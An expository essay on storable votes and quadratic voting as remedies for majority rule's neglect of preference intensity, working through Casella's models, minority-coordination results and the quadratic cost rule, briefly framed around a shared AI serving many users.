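# Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting: Expressing Strength of Preference over Many Decisions of a Shared AI

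## Majority rule, strength of preference and voting budgets

Storable votes and quadratic voting are voting rules for groups that have many decisions to make together. Both give each person the same limited number of votes and let her choose how many to use on each decision, so she can put more votes on the decisions she cares about. Economists proposed them for committees and referenda, but the problem they address also arises when many people share one AI system. An assistant that serves a town, for example, must repeatedly settle disagreements among its users about how it should behave. If it always follows the majority, the same people may lose every time. Some recent work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) treats alignment as a matter of collective choice for this sort of reason.

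The political scientist Robert Dahl called this difficulty the "problem of intensity" in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Majority rule counts how many people want something, but not how much they want it. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, summarise Dahl's view that a minority with strong feelings ought to be able to beat a majority that hardly cares, provided that both groups really feel that way. His reasons were partly ethical and partly practical. The political scientist Seth Hill notes that Dahl connected the problem with "one of the bloodiest civil wars" in Western history. Yet Dahl saw no realistic remedy, because intensities are hard to observe, it is hard to decide which disputes set an intense minority against an indifferent majority, and the rules of the American constitution serve other purposes. He still did not conclude that majority rule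 was good enough. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote the remark that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

### A group that loses every vote

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) gives a small example of the problem. A hundred people have three issues to decide, each with two options. Group A has 55 members and group B has 45, and on every issue all of A wants one option and all of B wants the other. The values below are what a person gains if her side wins the issue. She gains nothing if her side loses, and her gains from different issues add up.

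| Issue | Value to each A member | Value to each B member | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

The values measure intensity, or how much a person cares about winning one decision compared with the others. Intensity makes no difference under majority rule. A wins all three issues by 55 votes to 45, so each A member ends up with 6 and each B member with 0. A wins even issue 3, where B's total value is 135 and A's is 55. If the two groups disagreed on a million issues, the results would be the same as if only A could vote.

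B is a systematic minority, meaning a smaller group that disagrees with the majority on every decision. The term is purely political, so the group need not be an ethnic or religious minority.

Casella and colleagues consider this outcome unfair, because B's members never get their way, and inefficient, because on issue 3 the losers lose more than the winners gain. An outcome can be unfair without being inefficient. If B's members had valued the issues at 3, 2 and 1, as A's members do, A's total would be larger on every issue (165 to 135, 110 to 90 and 55 to 45). Majority rule would then produce the greatest possible sum, and B would still get nothing. Over a long series of decisions, however, the two groups' priorities are unlikely to keep matching. If intensities vary from one decision to the next, the smaller group will sooner or later have more at stake on some issues.

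The usual protections for minorities do not work well here. Courts can defend B's basic rights, but B's complaint concerns its preferences, and a minority can lose every ordinary decision with its rights intact. Under a supermajority rule requiring 60 votes out of 100, neither A nor B would ever reach the threshold, so the group would decide nothing. A unanimity rule, which in effect gives everyone a veto, would have the same result. A stalemate is not neutral in practice, because the existing arrangement continues, and if A prefers that arrangement, the veto does not help B.

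Members could also trade votes, or log-roll, with one member supporting another's cause in return for support on her own. This can work when each side needs something from the other. Here, A's members already win every issue without B's votes, and any bargain that let B win even one issue would leave all of them worse off. They might have agreed to such a bargain before they knew which group they would belong to, and Casella and colleagues judge the example from that point of view. In a group like this one, then, a minority's share of victories has to come from the voting rule itself.

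### Two rules built on a budget

Both rules give each person a voting budget, an equal, fixed stock of votes or credits to spread over several decisions. Whatever she uses on one decision is no longer available for the others.

Under storable votes, a person who does not use a vote on one decision can cast it on another. Every vote counts the same, and the side with more votes wins the decision.

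Under quadratic voting, each person receives the same number of credits, an artificial currency used to buy votes. Buying x votes on one decision costs x² credits. As before, the side with more votes wins.

Storable votes let a person concentrate more votes on one decision than quadratic voting does. Someone with nine storable votes can put all nine on a single decision. Under quadratic voting, nine credits are enough for one vote on each of nine decisions but only three votes on a single one, since the second vote takes three more credits and the third takes five. Under either rule, B in the example can try to win issue 3 by giving up votes elsewhere, but whether B succeeds depends on how A distributes its own votes.

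*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) introduced storable votes with the European Union in mind. It argued that a country should carry more weight when a fundamental interest is at stake, but should give up some influence over later decisions in return. In the original version, each committee member receives one new vote at every meeting and may save it for a later one. Casella and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which each voter must cast one regular vote on every decision and also has a stock of bonus votes to cast wherever she likes. For referenda, *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) reduces the stock to a single bonus vote per person.

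Quadratic voting began as a scheme for buying votes with real money. *Quadratic voting and the public good* traces its ancestry to work by Groves and Ledyard in 1977 and by Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1980. An obvious objection to using real money is that the rich can buy more votes than the poor. Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, argues that this objection does not apply to systems that give everyone equal credits, because nobody can buy or sell the credits. The discussion below concerns quadratic voting with credits.

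Both rules differ somewhat from cumulative voting, an older method for electing several candidates at once, in which a voter may give several votes to one candidate. American courts have recommended cumulative voting as a remedy where local elections shut minorities out. It applies to a single election, whereas storable votes apply to a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. Storable votes also differ from vote trading, although a voter in a sense trades with herself. As Casella points out, people who trade votes with each other must find partners, outbid rivals and enforce promises, and anyone left out of the deals loses influence. A voter who stores votes needs no partner, and when she casts many votes on one decision, the other voters automatically gain influence over the remaining decisions.

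A sensible voter considers both how much she cares about a decision and how likely her votes are to be pivotal, that is, to change the outcome. The votes cast are therefore not a direct measure of intensity. She may care a great deal about a decision and still cast no votes on it because her side is certain to win or certain to lose. Her choice also depends on the horizon, the number of decisions over which one budget must last. With several referenda on one ballot, she can compare them all before casting any votes, but in a committee that meets every month she must guess how much she will care about decisions that nobody has yet proposed.

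### Measuring how well a rule does

To compare voting rules, Casella and her co-authors use a measure called the share of surplus:

(W − R) / (W* − R)

Here W is total welfare under the rule, the sum of each voter's values for the issues her side wins. R is expected welfare if a coin toss settles each issue, and W* is welfare if each issue goes to the side with the greater total intensity. A rule that does only as well as a coin toss scores 0, and one that always picks the side with the greater total intensity scores 1.

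For majority rule in the example, W is 165 + 110 + 55 = 330. The values on both sides sum to 600, and a coin toss yields half of that on average, so R is 300. The best outcome gives issues 1 and 2 to A and issue 3 to B, so W* is 165 + 110 + 135 = 410. Majority rule therefore achieves 30/110 of the surplus, or about 27 per cent. Without subtracting R, majority rule would score 330/410, or about 80 per cent, but a coin toss would score about 73 per cent.

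A person who does not yet know her group can expect the same numbers divided by 100 people, which is 3.3 under majority rule, 3 under a coin toss and 4.1 under the best outcome.

A minority victory raises the score only if B wins the right issue. If B won issue 1 and A won the other two, welfare would fall to 45 + 110 + 55 = 210 and the share of surplus to about minus 82 per cent, far worse than tossing coins. The measure also does not reflect how welfare is distributed between the groups. In the variant where both groups rank the issues alike, majority rule scores a perfect 1 even though B's members get nothing, so it is always necessary to check separately who wins.

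### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

The totals in the table add together different people's values, which needs justification. Within one person, the numbers have a fairly clear meaning. Casella and colleagues suggest that they can represent either what she would pay to change an outcome or which gambles she would accept. On the second interpretation, a member of A is indifferent between losing issue 2 for certain and a coin toss between losing issue 1 and losing issue 3. Multiplying all her values by ten would not change her choices. But multiplying the values of B's members by ten and leaving A's alone would make B's total exceed A's on every issue, so the "best" outcome would be for B to win them all. We cannot tell which scale is right from how people choose among the issues.

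Casella and colleagues assume that everyone's intensities come from the same probability distribution, so each person has the same average intensity and feels strongly about the same proportion of decisions. They consider an alternative in which majority members' intensities range from 0 to 2 and minority members' from 0 to 1, and ask what could justify it. Adding up these intensities would seem to treat everyone equally but would count each majority member double. The common scale is therefore a decision to treat people as equals and isn't based on any measurement of their feelings.

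An equal budget puts the same decision into practice. Casella and Sanchez asked Californians to divide 100 points among four ballot propositions. They relate this method to relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's preferences to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. Relative utilitarianism is vulnerable to people who misreport their preferences. An equal budget partly reduces this problem, because a respondent who exaggerates on one proposition has fewer points for the others.

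Such a budget records a person's priorities but cannot record absolute need. Someone whose livelihood depends on all four propositions and someone who finds all four mildly interesting each have 100 points, and they may distribute them identically. As Casella and Sanchez acknowledge, the points have meaning only relative to the four propositions on the list. If a fifth is added that one group dreads, its members must take points away from the other four, although they care about those as much as before. Agenda control, the power to choose which decisions come to a vote, in what order and how they are divided, therefore matters more under a voting budget than when everyone has one vote on each question.

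### Whether intensity should count at all

Some critics, such as Kendall and Carey, deny that intense preferences deserve to win merely because they are intense. They imagine two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four people have mild preferences, while Mr Smith is tired and cares enormously about staying in to talk. Some theorists would say at once that he should have his way. Kendall and Carey are more concerned with cooperation, and think that a political system defeats its own purposes if it fails to secure as much cooperation as its members could give.

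In some decisions, voters have to judge what is true or right rather than say what they want. Peter Jones, in *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), questions whether intensity is relevant to these decisions. For example, a juror who is passionately convinced of a defendant's guilt does not deserve two votes.

Jeffers takes this line of thought further with a ballot of ten proposals, one of them a tax on electronic cigarettes, and ten credits for each voter. Smokers, sellers, doctors and worried parents will spend credits on the tax, while most other people will have a mild opinion about it and spend theirs elsewhere. The vote on the tax then loses the opinions of people who are less likely to be biased by a personal stake. Those opinions carry information, for instance about small nuisances that affect nearly everyone. Children, foreigners and future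 generations, who cannot vote, would also lose the chance to appeal to voters without a stake. Those who draft proposals would have less reason to moderate them, since they would no longer need these voters' support.

The general objection has a good reply. Neither rule rewards strong feeling as such, because a voter who concentrates her budget on one decision gives up influence on the others, and a majority that also cares can still outvote her. Majority rule is hardly neutral when the same people always lose. The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, granted that it would offend common sense for a lukewarm bare majority to overrule passionate dissenters, but thought this would hardly ever happen except perhaps with "alienated or permanent" minorities, which are the minorities in question here. The fairness complaint also does not depend on adding up the intensities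 of voters' preferences.

The reply is weaker against Jones and Jeffers. Their point seems right for matters of judgement, which is a reason not to decide those with a voting budget. For matters of preference, regular votes partly answer Jeffers's worry, because even people without a stake keep a say in every decision. Jeffers offers no empirical test and accepts that credits probably improve outcomes when few of a decision's costs are spread thinly over many people, everyone affected can vote, and the opposing interests are represented roughly equally. The example's split of 55 to 45 comes close to meeting the last condition, but a minority of five in a hundred would not.

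## Storable votes in theory

Casella designed the original storable-votes rule for a committee that meets regularly and settles one yes-or-no question each time. Her example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, whose members decide at each meeting whether to change interest rates. They come from countries with different economic needs, so they may disagree about the decision and how much it matters. The European Union needs majority voting to decide quickly, but Casella feared that European integration could collapse if majorities ignored each country's priorities.

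Members receive one new vote at each meeting and can store it. A member who casts none at the first meeting can cast up to two at the second, or abstain again and have three at the third. If the votes tie, the preferences of members who cast none decide the outcome, and if they can't, a coin toss does. Everyone knows how many votes the others hold. Members may not borrow votes from future meetings, partly because they could then use up their successors' influence.

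In Casella's model, each member assigns a proposal a value between −1 and 1. The sign shows whether she favors or opposes it, and the size shows how strongly. She is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal, and her valuation is independent of her later valuations and of other members' valuations, so nobody belongs to a permanent minority. She knows how strongly she feels about today's proposal, but only how strongly she tends to feel about later ones.

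### Two voters and two meetings

Suppose that Ann and Ben meet twice, that every intensity between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that both meetings count equally. Each has one vote at the first meeting and receives another before the second. At the second meeting they have no reason to save votes, so both cast all they have. Their only choice is therefore whether to use the first vote at the first meeting or save it for the second.

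Ann and Ben agree half of the time. When they disagree, whoever casts more votes wins, and a coin toss decides if they cast the same number. Ann therefore gets her way with probability 1/2 if she casts fewer votes than Ben, 3/4 if she casts the same number, and 1 if she casts more. Whatever Ben does, using her vote today adds 1/4 to her chance of getting her way today, and storing it adds 1/4 to her chance at the next meeting. Her intensity at the next meeting will be 1/2 on average, so she should use her vote if her intensity today exceeds 1/2 and store it otherwise.

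With ordinary votes, Ann would win the first decision 75 per cent of the time, however strongly she felt. With storable votes, she wins 87.5 per cent of the time when her intensity is above 1/2 and 62.5 per cent when it is below. She wins just as often overall, but more of her wins are on decisions she feels strongly about.

On Casella's scale, where a coin toss has an expected value of zero, the two meetings together are worth 0.25 to each voter with ordinary votes and 0.28125 with storable votes. The whole gain comes from the first meeting, whose value rises from 0.125 to 0.15625. The second is still worth 0.125, because the possible benefit of having more votes than the other person cancels the risk of having fewer. Always choosing the side with the greater total intensity would be worth 1/3 over the two meetings, so storable votes raise the share of that surplus achieved from 75 to about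 84 per cent.

Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 makes Ann better off than ordinary voting would, even if Ben uses a different one, as long as she gives both meetings equal weight. Casella also proves that two voters gain over any longer series of meetings and for any continuous distribution of intensities. One of them may run low on votes and be the weaker party for several meetings. But each is equally likely to be that voter, and averaged over the stronger and weaker positions, they do at least as well as with ordinary votes.

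### Why voters use thresholds

The calculations become harder with larger committees and more meetings, but a voter's best strategy still consists of thresholds. Casella proves that the game has an equilibrium in threshold strategies, meaning that no voter can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose Ann has several votes and is deciding whether to cast a third vote on today's proposal. Let P be the amount that this vote would add to her probability of winning today, C the expected future benefit she would give up by casting it, and v her intensity. The third vote is worth casting if

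v × P ≥ C

Neither P nor C depends on v, because the other voters cannot see how strongly she feels and her intensity now doesn't predict her intensity later. So if the third vote is worth casting at an intensity of 0.6, it is also worth casting at 0.8, and the number of votes she casts never falls as her intensity rises. Because votes come in whole numbers, the range of intensities from 0 to 1 divides into intervals, and she casts the same number of votes at every intensity within an interval.

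The thresholds depend on how many votes everyone holds and how many meetings remain. Casella calculates them backwards from the last meeting, where everyone casts all their remaining votes. This soon becomes laborious, because two voters who hold four votes each can produce 25 different situations at the next meeting. If there are two voters and both follow a simpler rule of thumb, they still gain over ordinary voting. A voter with k votes divides the range of intensities into k + 1 equal intervals, then casts no votes if their intensity falls in the lowest interval, one if it falls in the next, and so on up to k.

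The argument for thresholds relies on intensities being unrelated over time. If caring about today's proposal were a sign that Ann would care even more about next month's, C would rise with v, and she might sensibly hold back votes on a question she felt strongly about.

### Committees of more than two

With more than two voters, storable votes sometimes do worse than ordinary votes. For two meetings and uniformly distributed intensities, Casella finds a gain for every committee size except three and five. Small committees with an even number of members gain the most, mainly because under ordinary voting they often split equally and a coin toss decides. Storable votes break many of these ties because members can cast unequal numbers of votes.

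In a committee of three, each member already gets her way three times out of four under ordinary voting, since she loses only when both others oppose her. Under storable votes, a member can win alone if the other two have stored their votes. This benefits the committee only if she cares much more than they do. If intensities are polarised, so that most members feel strongly most of the time, those who vote care only slightly more than those who abstain, and overriding the majority brings little benefit. Storable votes do better when strong feelings are rare.

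Leftover votes cause a further loss at the last meeting. Suppose two members use their votes at the first meeting and the third member, Carl, stores his. At the second meeting Carl has two votes and the others have one each. If both oppose him, the votes tie and he wins half the time. He will cast both votes however little he cares, since they become worthless after this meeting. His chance of getting his way rises from 3/4 to 7/8, but the chance of each of the others falls from 3/4 to 5/8. The average chance falls with no offsetting gain, because Carl's extra vote no longer shows that he feels strongly about the question.

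With uniform intensities, Casella's formulas imply that members use their first vote when their intensity exceeds about 0.36. With ordinary votes, each meeting has a value of 0.125. With storable votes, the value of the first rises to about 0.132 but the value of the second falls to about 0.116, so the total is roughly 1 per cent lower.

A longer series of meetings helps because votes reflect intensity at every meeting except the last, and the last becomes a smaller part of the whole. In Casella's simulations of three-member committees, however, storable votes compared worse with ordinary voting over three meetings than over two, because members had more chances to end up with unequal stocks of votes. Their relative performance then improved steadily as meetings were added. When mild feelings were more common than strong ones, storable votes did better than ordinary voting once the series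 was long enough. With uniform intensities, they still did worse in the longest series she simulated.

A long series of decisions also requires members to commit to the voting rule. As the end approaches, members with few votes left may want to renegotiate the rule, but Casella assumes they cannot.

### Two theorems about systematic minorities

So far, any member might be on the winning side next time. *Minorities and Storable Votes* models a majority of M people and a minority of m people who disagree on every proposal. T proposals come up one after another, and everyone has one regular vote on each, plus the same number of bonus votes. Intensities in both groups follow the same distribution. The theorems distinguish between groups whose members feel strongly about different proposals and groups whose members all share the same intensity on each proposal.

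The first theorem applies to both kinds of group and gives conditions under which the minority can win. If the minority has at least two members and everyone has enough bonus votes, the minority sometimes wins in at least one equilibrium. If there are also more proposals than majority members (T > M), the minority sometimes wins in every equilibrium.

The condition T > M matters because without it a minority can lose every decision, with no member able to change that alone. Suppose there are two proposals and everyone divides her bonus votes equally between them. The larger group then wins both, just as under majority rule. A minority member can move at most half of her bonus votes from one proposal to the other, but the majority's lead is at least one vote larger than that. Nobody can do better by changing only her own votes, so this is an equilibrium no matter how many bonus votes people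 have. Over a long enough series, a single minority member who saves up her votes can overturn at least one decision.

The second theorem concerns total welfare. It applies when all members of a group share the same intensity, the minority is more than half the size of the majority (m > M/2), and the number of proposals is below a limit that depends on M and m. The second condition means that the minority makes up more than a third of all voters. Under these conditions, for some number of bonus votes, there is an equilibrium with higher expected welfare than majority rule, judged before people know which group they will be in. The limit on proposals is needed only because votes come in whole numbers. If votes could be divided, the result would hold for a series of any length.

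A committee with a majority of three and a minority of two illustrates how the gain arises. There are two proposals, and each member has two bonus votes. Intensities are uniformly distributed, and members of the same group share the same intensity on each proposal. Including regular votes, the minority has 8 votes and the majority has 12. In the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues describe, the minority casts 6 votes on the first proposal if its intensity is above 1/2 and 2 if it is below. The majority casts 7 or 5, and never fewer than 5, because the minority could then win a proposal by casting 4 votes on each.

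The minority wins the first proposal, by 6 votes to 5, when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. This happens a quarter of the time. On average, the two minority members gain 0.75 each, or 1.5 in total, and the three majority members lose 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. The minority wins the second proposal, also by 6 to 5, when it cared little about the first and the majority cared a lot. This also happens a quarter of the time, but it lowers welfare, because the votes members have left don't depend on how much they care about the second proposal. On average, the minority gains 1 in total and the majority loses 1.5.

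In this example, storable votes improve fairness much more than efficiency. Expected welfare rises from 3 to 3.0625, and the share of surplus from about 53 to 60 per cent. A minority member's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.3125, while a majority member's falls from 1 to 0.8125.

### Hide and seek

In these models each group's intensities are private, so the majority doesn't know which proposals the minority will contest. If it did, it could concentrate its votes on them. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) isolates this problem by assuming that all issues matter equally to everyone. A committee votes on K issues at the same time, and each member has K votes to divide among them.

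Against a majority that spreads its votes evenly, a minority can put all its votes on a few issues and win those. A majority that guesses the minority's targets, however, can move enough votes there to defend them. This resembles the Colonel Blotto game in game theory, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. In storable voting, however, each voter decides individually where to use votes, so members of a group may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing.

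If M < m + K, the minority wins sometimes in every equilibrium. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium in which everyone casts one vote on each issue and the minority loses every issue. Again, no one can change an outcome alone, because the majority leads by M − m votes on every issue and a minority member who moves all her votes to one issue adds only K − 1 votes there.

But a minority member loses nothing by concentrating her votes, and if enough others do the same, they can win. Casella and colleagues prove that a minority can secure some victories, whatever the majority does, if

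M ≤ m × K

Each minority member must concentrate her votes on a small enough number of issues, chosen at random with equal probability. The majority has M × K votes for K issues, so at least one issue receives no more than M of them. There is some chance that all the minority members choose that issue and equal or exceed the majority's total. The minority members need not follow identical strategies, and the result holds even if the majority coordinates perfectly.

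If M is greater than m × K, the minority has no hope against a majority that spreads its votes evenly. Every issue then receives M majority votes, which is more than the minority has altogether. Smaller minorities therefore need longer lists of issues:

| Minority's share of the group | Majority members for each minority member | Smallest K that allows any victories | Share of issues won at that K if the minority acts together and the majority spreads its votes evenly |
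|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 1/18, or 5.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 1/198, or 0.5% |

The last column equals 1/(2K). At the smallest possible K, the minority has just enough votes to tie on one issue, which it wins half the time. One voter facing 99 others over 99 issues can therefore expect half a victory in the whole series. If the majority coordinates, it can put 100 votes on each of 98 issues and its one remaining vote on the last. She then wins only if she chooses that last issue, and her expected share of victories falls to 1 in 9,801.

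Coordination within the minority matters even more. Suppose 20 people face 80 over four issues, the 80 spread their votes evenly, and each of the 20 puts all four votes on an issue chosen at random. The minority can tie only if all 20 choose the same issue. Their expected share of victories is less than one in a trillion, compared with one in eight if they agree on an issue beforehand. The condition M ≤ m × K therefore shows only whether a minority can win, and an uncoordinated minority near the limit has almost no chance of doing so.

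Larger minorities can win some issues without an agreement. Casella and colleagues consider a majority of ten members voting on four issues, with each minority member putting all her votes on one issue chosen at random. They calculate that six minority members win 14 to 21 per cent of the issues, and seven win 20 to 28 per cent. The lower figures assume that the majority responds as well as possible, and the higher figures assume that it votes at random.

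When both groups can coordinate, the classic Blotto solution provides another benchmark. If votes are divisible, the majority assigns each issue a random number of votes between 0 and 2M. The minority contests only a fraction m/M of the issues, putting a random number of votes from the same range on each. It wins half of those it contests, so its share of victories is m/(2M). The minority must have enough votes to put 2M on one issue, which requires K ≥ 2M/m, twice the minimum in the table. A coordinated minority of 20 per cent could then secure an eighth of the decisions even against the majority's best play, well short of its proportional share.

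Majorities can also fail to coordinate. When a majority of five faces a minority of four over three issues, in one equilibrium the majority puts all its votes on one issue and the minority wins the other two, because no majority member can change either result by moving only their own votes. Casella and colleagues doubt that real voters would reach this equilibrium, since each group would have to know which issues the other will leave alone. In their laboratory experiments, minority members generally concentrated their votes without being told to.

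### The group of 55 and 45

In the earlier example, A's 55 members valued the three issues at 3, 2 and 1, and B's 45 members valued them at 1, 2 and 3. Suppose each member now has three votes to divide among the issues. The condition M ≤ m × K holds, since 55 is less than 45 × 3 = 135, so B can secure some victories. But 55 is more than 45 + 3, so there is also an equilibrium in which everyone casts one vote on each issue and B loses all three. Ruling out this equilibrium would take at least eleven issues.

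In a better equilibrium, A's members still cast one vote on each issue, but B's members put all three votes on issue 3. B wins that issue by 135 votes to 55, and A wins the other two. Total welfare rises from 330 to 410, the highest possible. Nobody can change any of the results alone, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. Whether B wins anything therefore depends on whether its members expect each other to concentrate their votes.

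A's members could coordinate to defend issue 3, but they would need at least 136 of their 165 votes to be sure of winning it. That would leave at most 29 votes for the two issues they care about more, and B could win one of those if it anticipated the change. A majority therefore has good reason to concede an issue it cares little about.

If both groups value the issues at 3, 2 and 1, B can no longer rely on concentrating its votes on its top issue, because that is also the issue A is most likely to defend. B must instead choose its targets unpredictably. Suppose each B member puts all three votes on one issue chosen at random, while A spreads its votes evenly. B wins a given issue if at least 19 of its 45 members choose it, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. B gains something, but total welfare falls because A has more at stake on every issue.

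### A single bonus vote for large electorates

Such strategies are hard for voters in a referendum to work out. Casella and Gelman propose giving each voter one regular vote per proposal and a single bonus vote, which makes the choice much simpler. If intensities follow the same distribution on every proposal, and neither side of any proposal tends to feel more strongly, the only equilibrium is for each voter to use the bonus vote on the proposal she cares about most.

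The bonus vote can carry a different weight from a regular vote. A heavier bonus vote gives a voter more influence over her favourite proposal, but it also lets other people's bonus votes outweigh her regular votes on other proposals. With uniform intensities, the best weight is one regular vote, however many proposals there are. The gain is largest with three proposals, where the bonus vote's improvement over a coin toss is 6 per cent larger than majority rule's. Any weight below two regular votes raises expected welfare, regardless of the number of proposals. If most people feel strongly about most proposals, the weight should be smaller.

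When some proposals arouse stronger feelings than others, voters should take this into account, because a bonus vote is less likely to be pivotal on a controversial proposal that attracts many other bonus votes. In one of Casella and Gelman's examples with two proposals, a voter does best to use her bonus vote on the less controversial one even if she cares about it 10 per cent less. But voters can skip this calculation and still gain over majority rule if the bonus vote's weight is small enough and they all use it on the proposal that matters most to them.

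Giving voters more than one bonus vote may add nothing. In some plausible cases, if voters can combine their bonus votes, everyone puts them all on their top priority, as if they had one heavier vote. So Casella and Sanchez treat regular votes plus a single bonus vote as the best form of storable votes for large elections.

One bonus vote, worth one regular vote, would be enough for B to win issue 3 in the original example. If everyone uses it on her top priority, A wins issue 1 by 110 to 45 and issue 2 by 55 to 45, and B wins issue 3 by 90 to 55. A bonus vote this light adds little noise, but it doesn't help a small minority. It can at most double a group's votes on a proposal, so a minority of less than a third always loses. To win outright, a minority of 20 per cent would need a bonus vote worth more than three regular votes, one of 10 per cent would need more than eight, and one of 1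 per cent more than 98. These weights are all above the level of two that is safe with uniform intensities.

### When minority victories raise total welfare in a large group

In large groups, the efficiency argument for protecting a minority depends on whether its members' intensities are correlated. Suppose that 55 million people oppose 45 million on every issue, and that each person's intensity is independent of everyone else's. With so many people, the average intensity will be almost exactly the same on both sides. If it is 1/2, the majority has a total of about 27.5 million at stake on every issue and the minority about 22.5 million. Every minority victory then reduces total welfare, even if it is fair.

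This changes if a minority's members tend to care about the same things, for instance because one policy threatens them all. Their average intensity can then be high on some issues and low on others, however many members there are. Casella and colleagues compare voting rules for two very large groups of almost equal size, with two proposals, two bonus votes per person, and intensities shared within each group. Expected welfare per person is 1/2 under majority rule, 9/16 under storable votes, and 2/3 if the side with the greater total intensity always wins. Storable votes thus achieve three eighths of the possible gain over majority rule, which does no better here than a coin toss.

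Casella and Gelman find much the same for referenda. If supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average, the bonus vote's advantage per person shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The advantage persists if the electorate splits evenly, one side feels more strongly on average, and that side casts more of the bonus votes. With average intensities of 2/3 and 1/2, for example, expected welfare in a very large electorate is about 14 per cent higher than under majority rule. An even split is a reasonable assumption for some ballots, since a study of more than 800 Californian propositions found that the legislature tended to leave closely contested questions to the voters.

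### Linking many decisions

Storable votes link separate decisions through a budget, as does a very similar rule that the economist Rafael Hortala-Vallve developed independently. Storable votes do not generally achieve the best possible outcome, and even Ann and Ben fell short of it.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show that a group can get as close as it likes to the best outcome if it links enough decisions. People have an incentive to exaggerate when they are asked about a single decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore give each person a budget of reports instead of a budget of votes. The proportions of decisions on which she reports strong feelings, mild feelings and so on must match the underlying distribution of preferences. If people feel strongly about a tenth of decisions, she can report strong feelings about only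 a tenth of them. Exaggerating on one decision would force her to understate her feelings on another, so she does best by being as truthful as the budget allows.

As the number of decisions grows, the welfare lost to misreporting becomes negligible. This is true in every equilibrium, so a group cannot get stuck in a bad one, as it can under storable votes. People cannot manipulate the outcome by acting together, and nobody has to pay anyone else. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, later found that one bound in the original paper was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the fraction of untruthful reports still vanishes.

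If intensities are uniformly distributed, the budget amounts to asking people to rank the decisions by how much they care about each. In Casella and Gelman's version for k proposals, each voter receives bonus votes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k − 1, and may use only one of them on any proposal. Measured against a coin toss, this improves on majority rule by 8 per cent with three proposals and 11 per cent with five. With very many proposals the improvement approaches 15 per cent, the most any rule could achieve. A single bonus vote improves on majority rule by 6 per cent with three proposals but only 1 per cent with fifty.

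However, to set the budget, the designer must know how people's intensities are distributed before they report anything. If she assumes that people feel strongly about a tenth of decisions when the true figure is a third, they will have to hide many of their real priorities. The right weights for the bonus votes are also hard to work out when intensities are not uniform, and Casella and Gelman could not find a simple formula for them.

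The theorem also requires that intensities follow the same distribution for every decision, and that each person's intensities be independent of other people's. Casella and Gelman point out that real referenda often violate the first condition, since some concern the hunting season and others divorce. A minority whose members all care about the same issues violates the second, and in a large group this is the kind of minority whose victories can raise total welfare.

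## Quadratic voting in theory

In quadratic voting, the designer sets a price for votes, and each person decides how many are worth buying. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how strength of preference is distributed across people, which a budget of reports would require.

### Why the cost is the square

The nth vote on a decision costs 2n − 1 credits, so the price of one more vote rises in step with the number a person has already bought. Suppose a voter would give up v credits to have her side win rather than lose, and each extra vote adds the same amount, p, to its chance of winning. If she buys x votes, which may include fractions of a vote, her expected gain is

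p × v × x − x²

One more vote is worth pv to her and costs about 2x. She should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens at

x = pv / 2

Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, each side's votes add up to p/2 times its total intensity, so the side with the greater total intensity wins.

Three neighbours are deciding whether to hold a street party. Two would each give up 20 credits to prevent it, and the third would give up 60 to have it. If each believes a vote adds ten percentage points to her chance of winning, the opponents buy one vote each and the supporter buys three, for nine credits. The party goes ahead by three votes to two. Majority rule would have stopped it, although the supporter has 60 credits at stake and the opponents only 40 between them.

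No other power would do. If x votes cost x to the power a, the same reasoning makes votes proportional to v to the power 1/(a − 1):

| Cost of x votes | Votes bought by someone who cares twice as much |
|---|---|
| x to the power 1.1 | 1,024 times as many |
| x to the power 1.5 | 4 times as many |
| x² | 2 times as many |
| x³ | 1.41 times as many |
| x to the power 11 | 1.07 times as many |

If the price of each extra vote rises very steeply, nearly everyone buys one vote, as under majority rule. If the price is nearly constant, the person who cares most buys almost all the votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that, if all voters agree on p, the quadratic rule is the only one that picks the right side for every value of p, every number of voters and every set of intensities.

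If every vote costs the same, a voter who finds one vote worth buying will find the next worth buying too, so she spends her whole fixed budget on the decision where p × v is highest. Lalley and Weyl object to storable votes for this reason, writing that such rules "induce dictatorship of the most intense voters". That is too strong when budgets are equal, because no voter has more votes to cast than any other. Each decision would be made by the people who rank it first. In the example of 55 and 45, A's members would put everything on issue 1 and B's members everything on issue 3, and nobody would vote on issue 2. But a single vote would then decide issue 2, so p could not be the same for every issue. In the small committees that Casella studied, p also changes with the number of votes a member has already cast, which gives members a reason to spread their votes.

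### Buying votes with money

In the money version, a group makes one decision and people pay for their votes in cash. Each person then receives the average of what the others paid. If the three neighbours had used dollars, the opponents would have paid $1 each and the supporter $9. Each opponent would get back $5 and the supporter $1, so each opponent would lose the vote but gain $4. A person's refund does not depend on her own votes, so it gives her no reason to change them.

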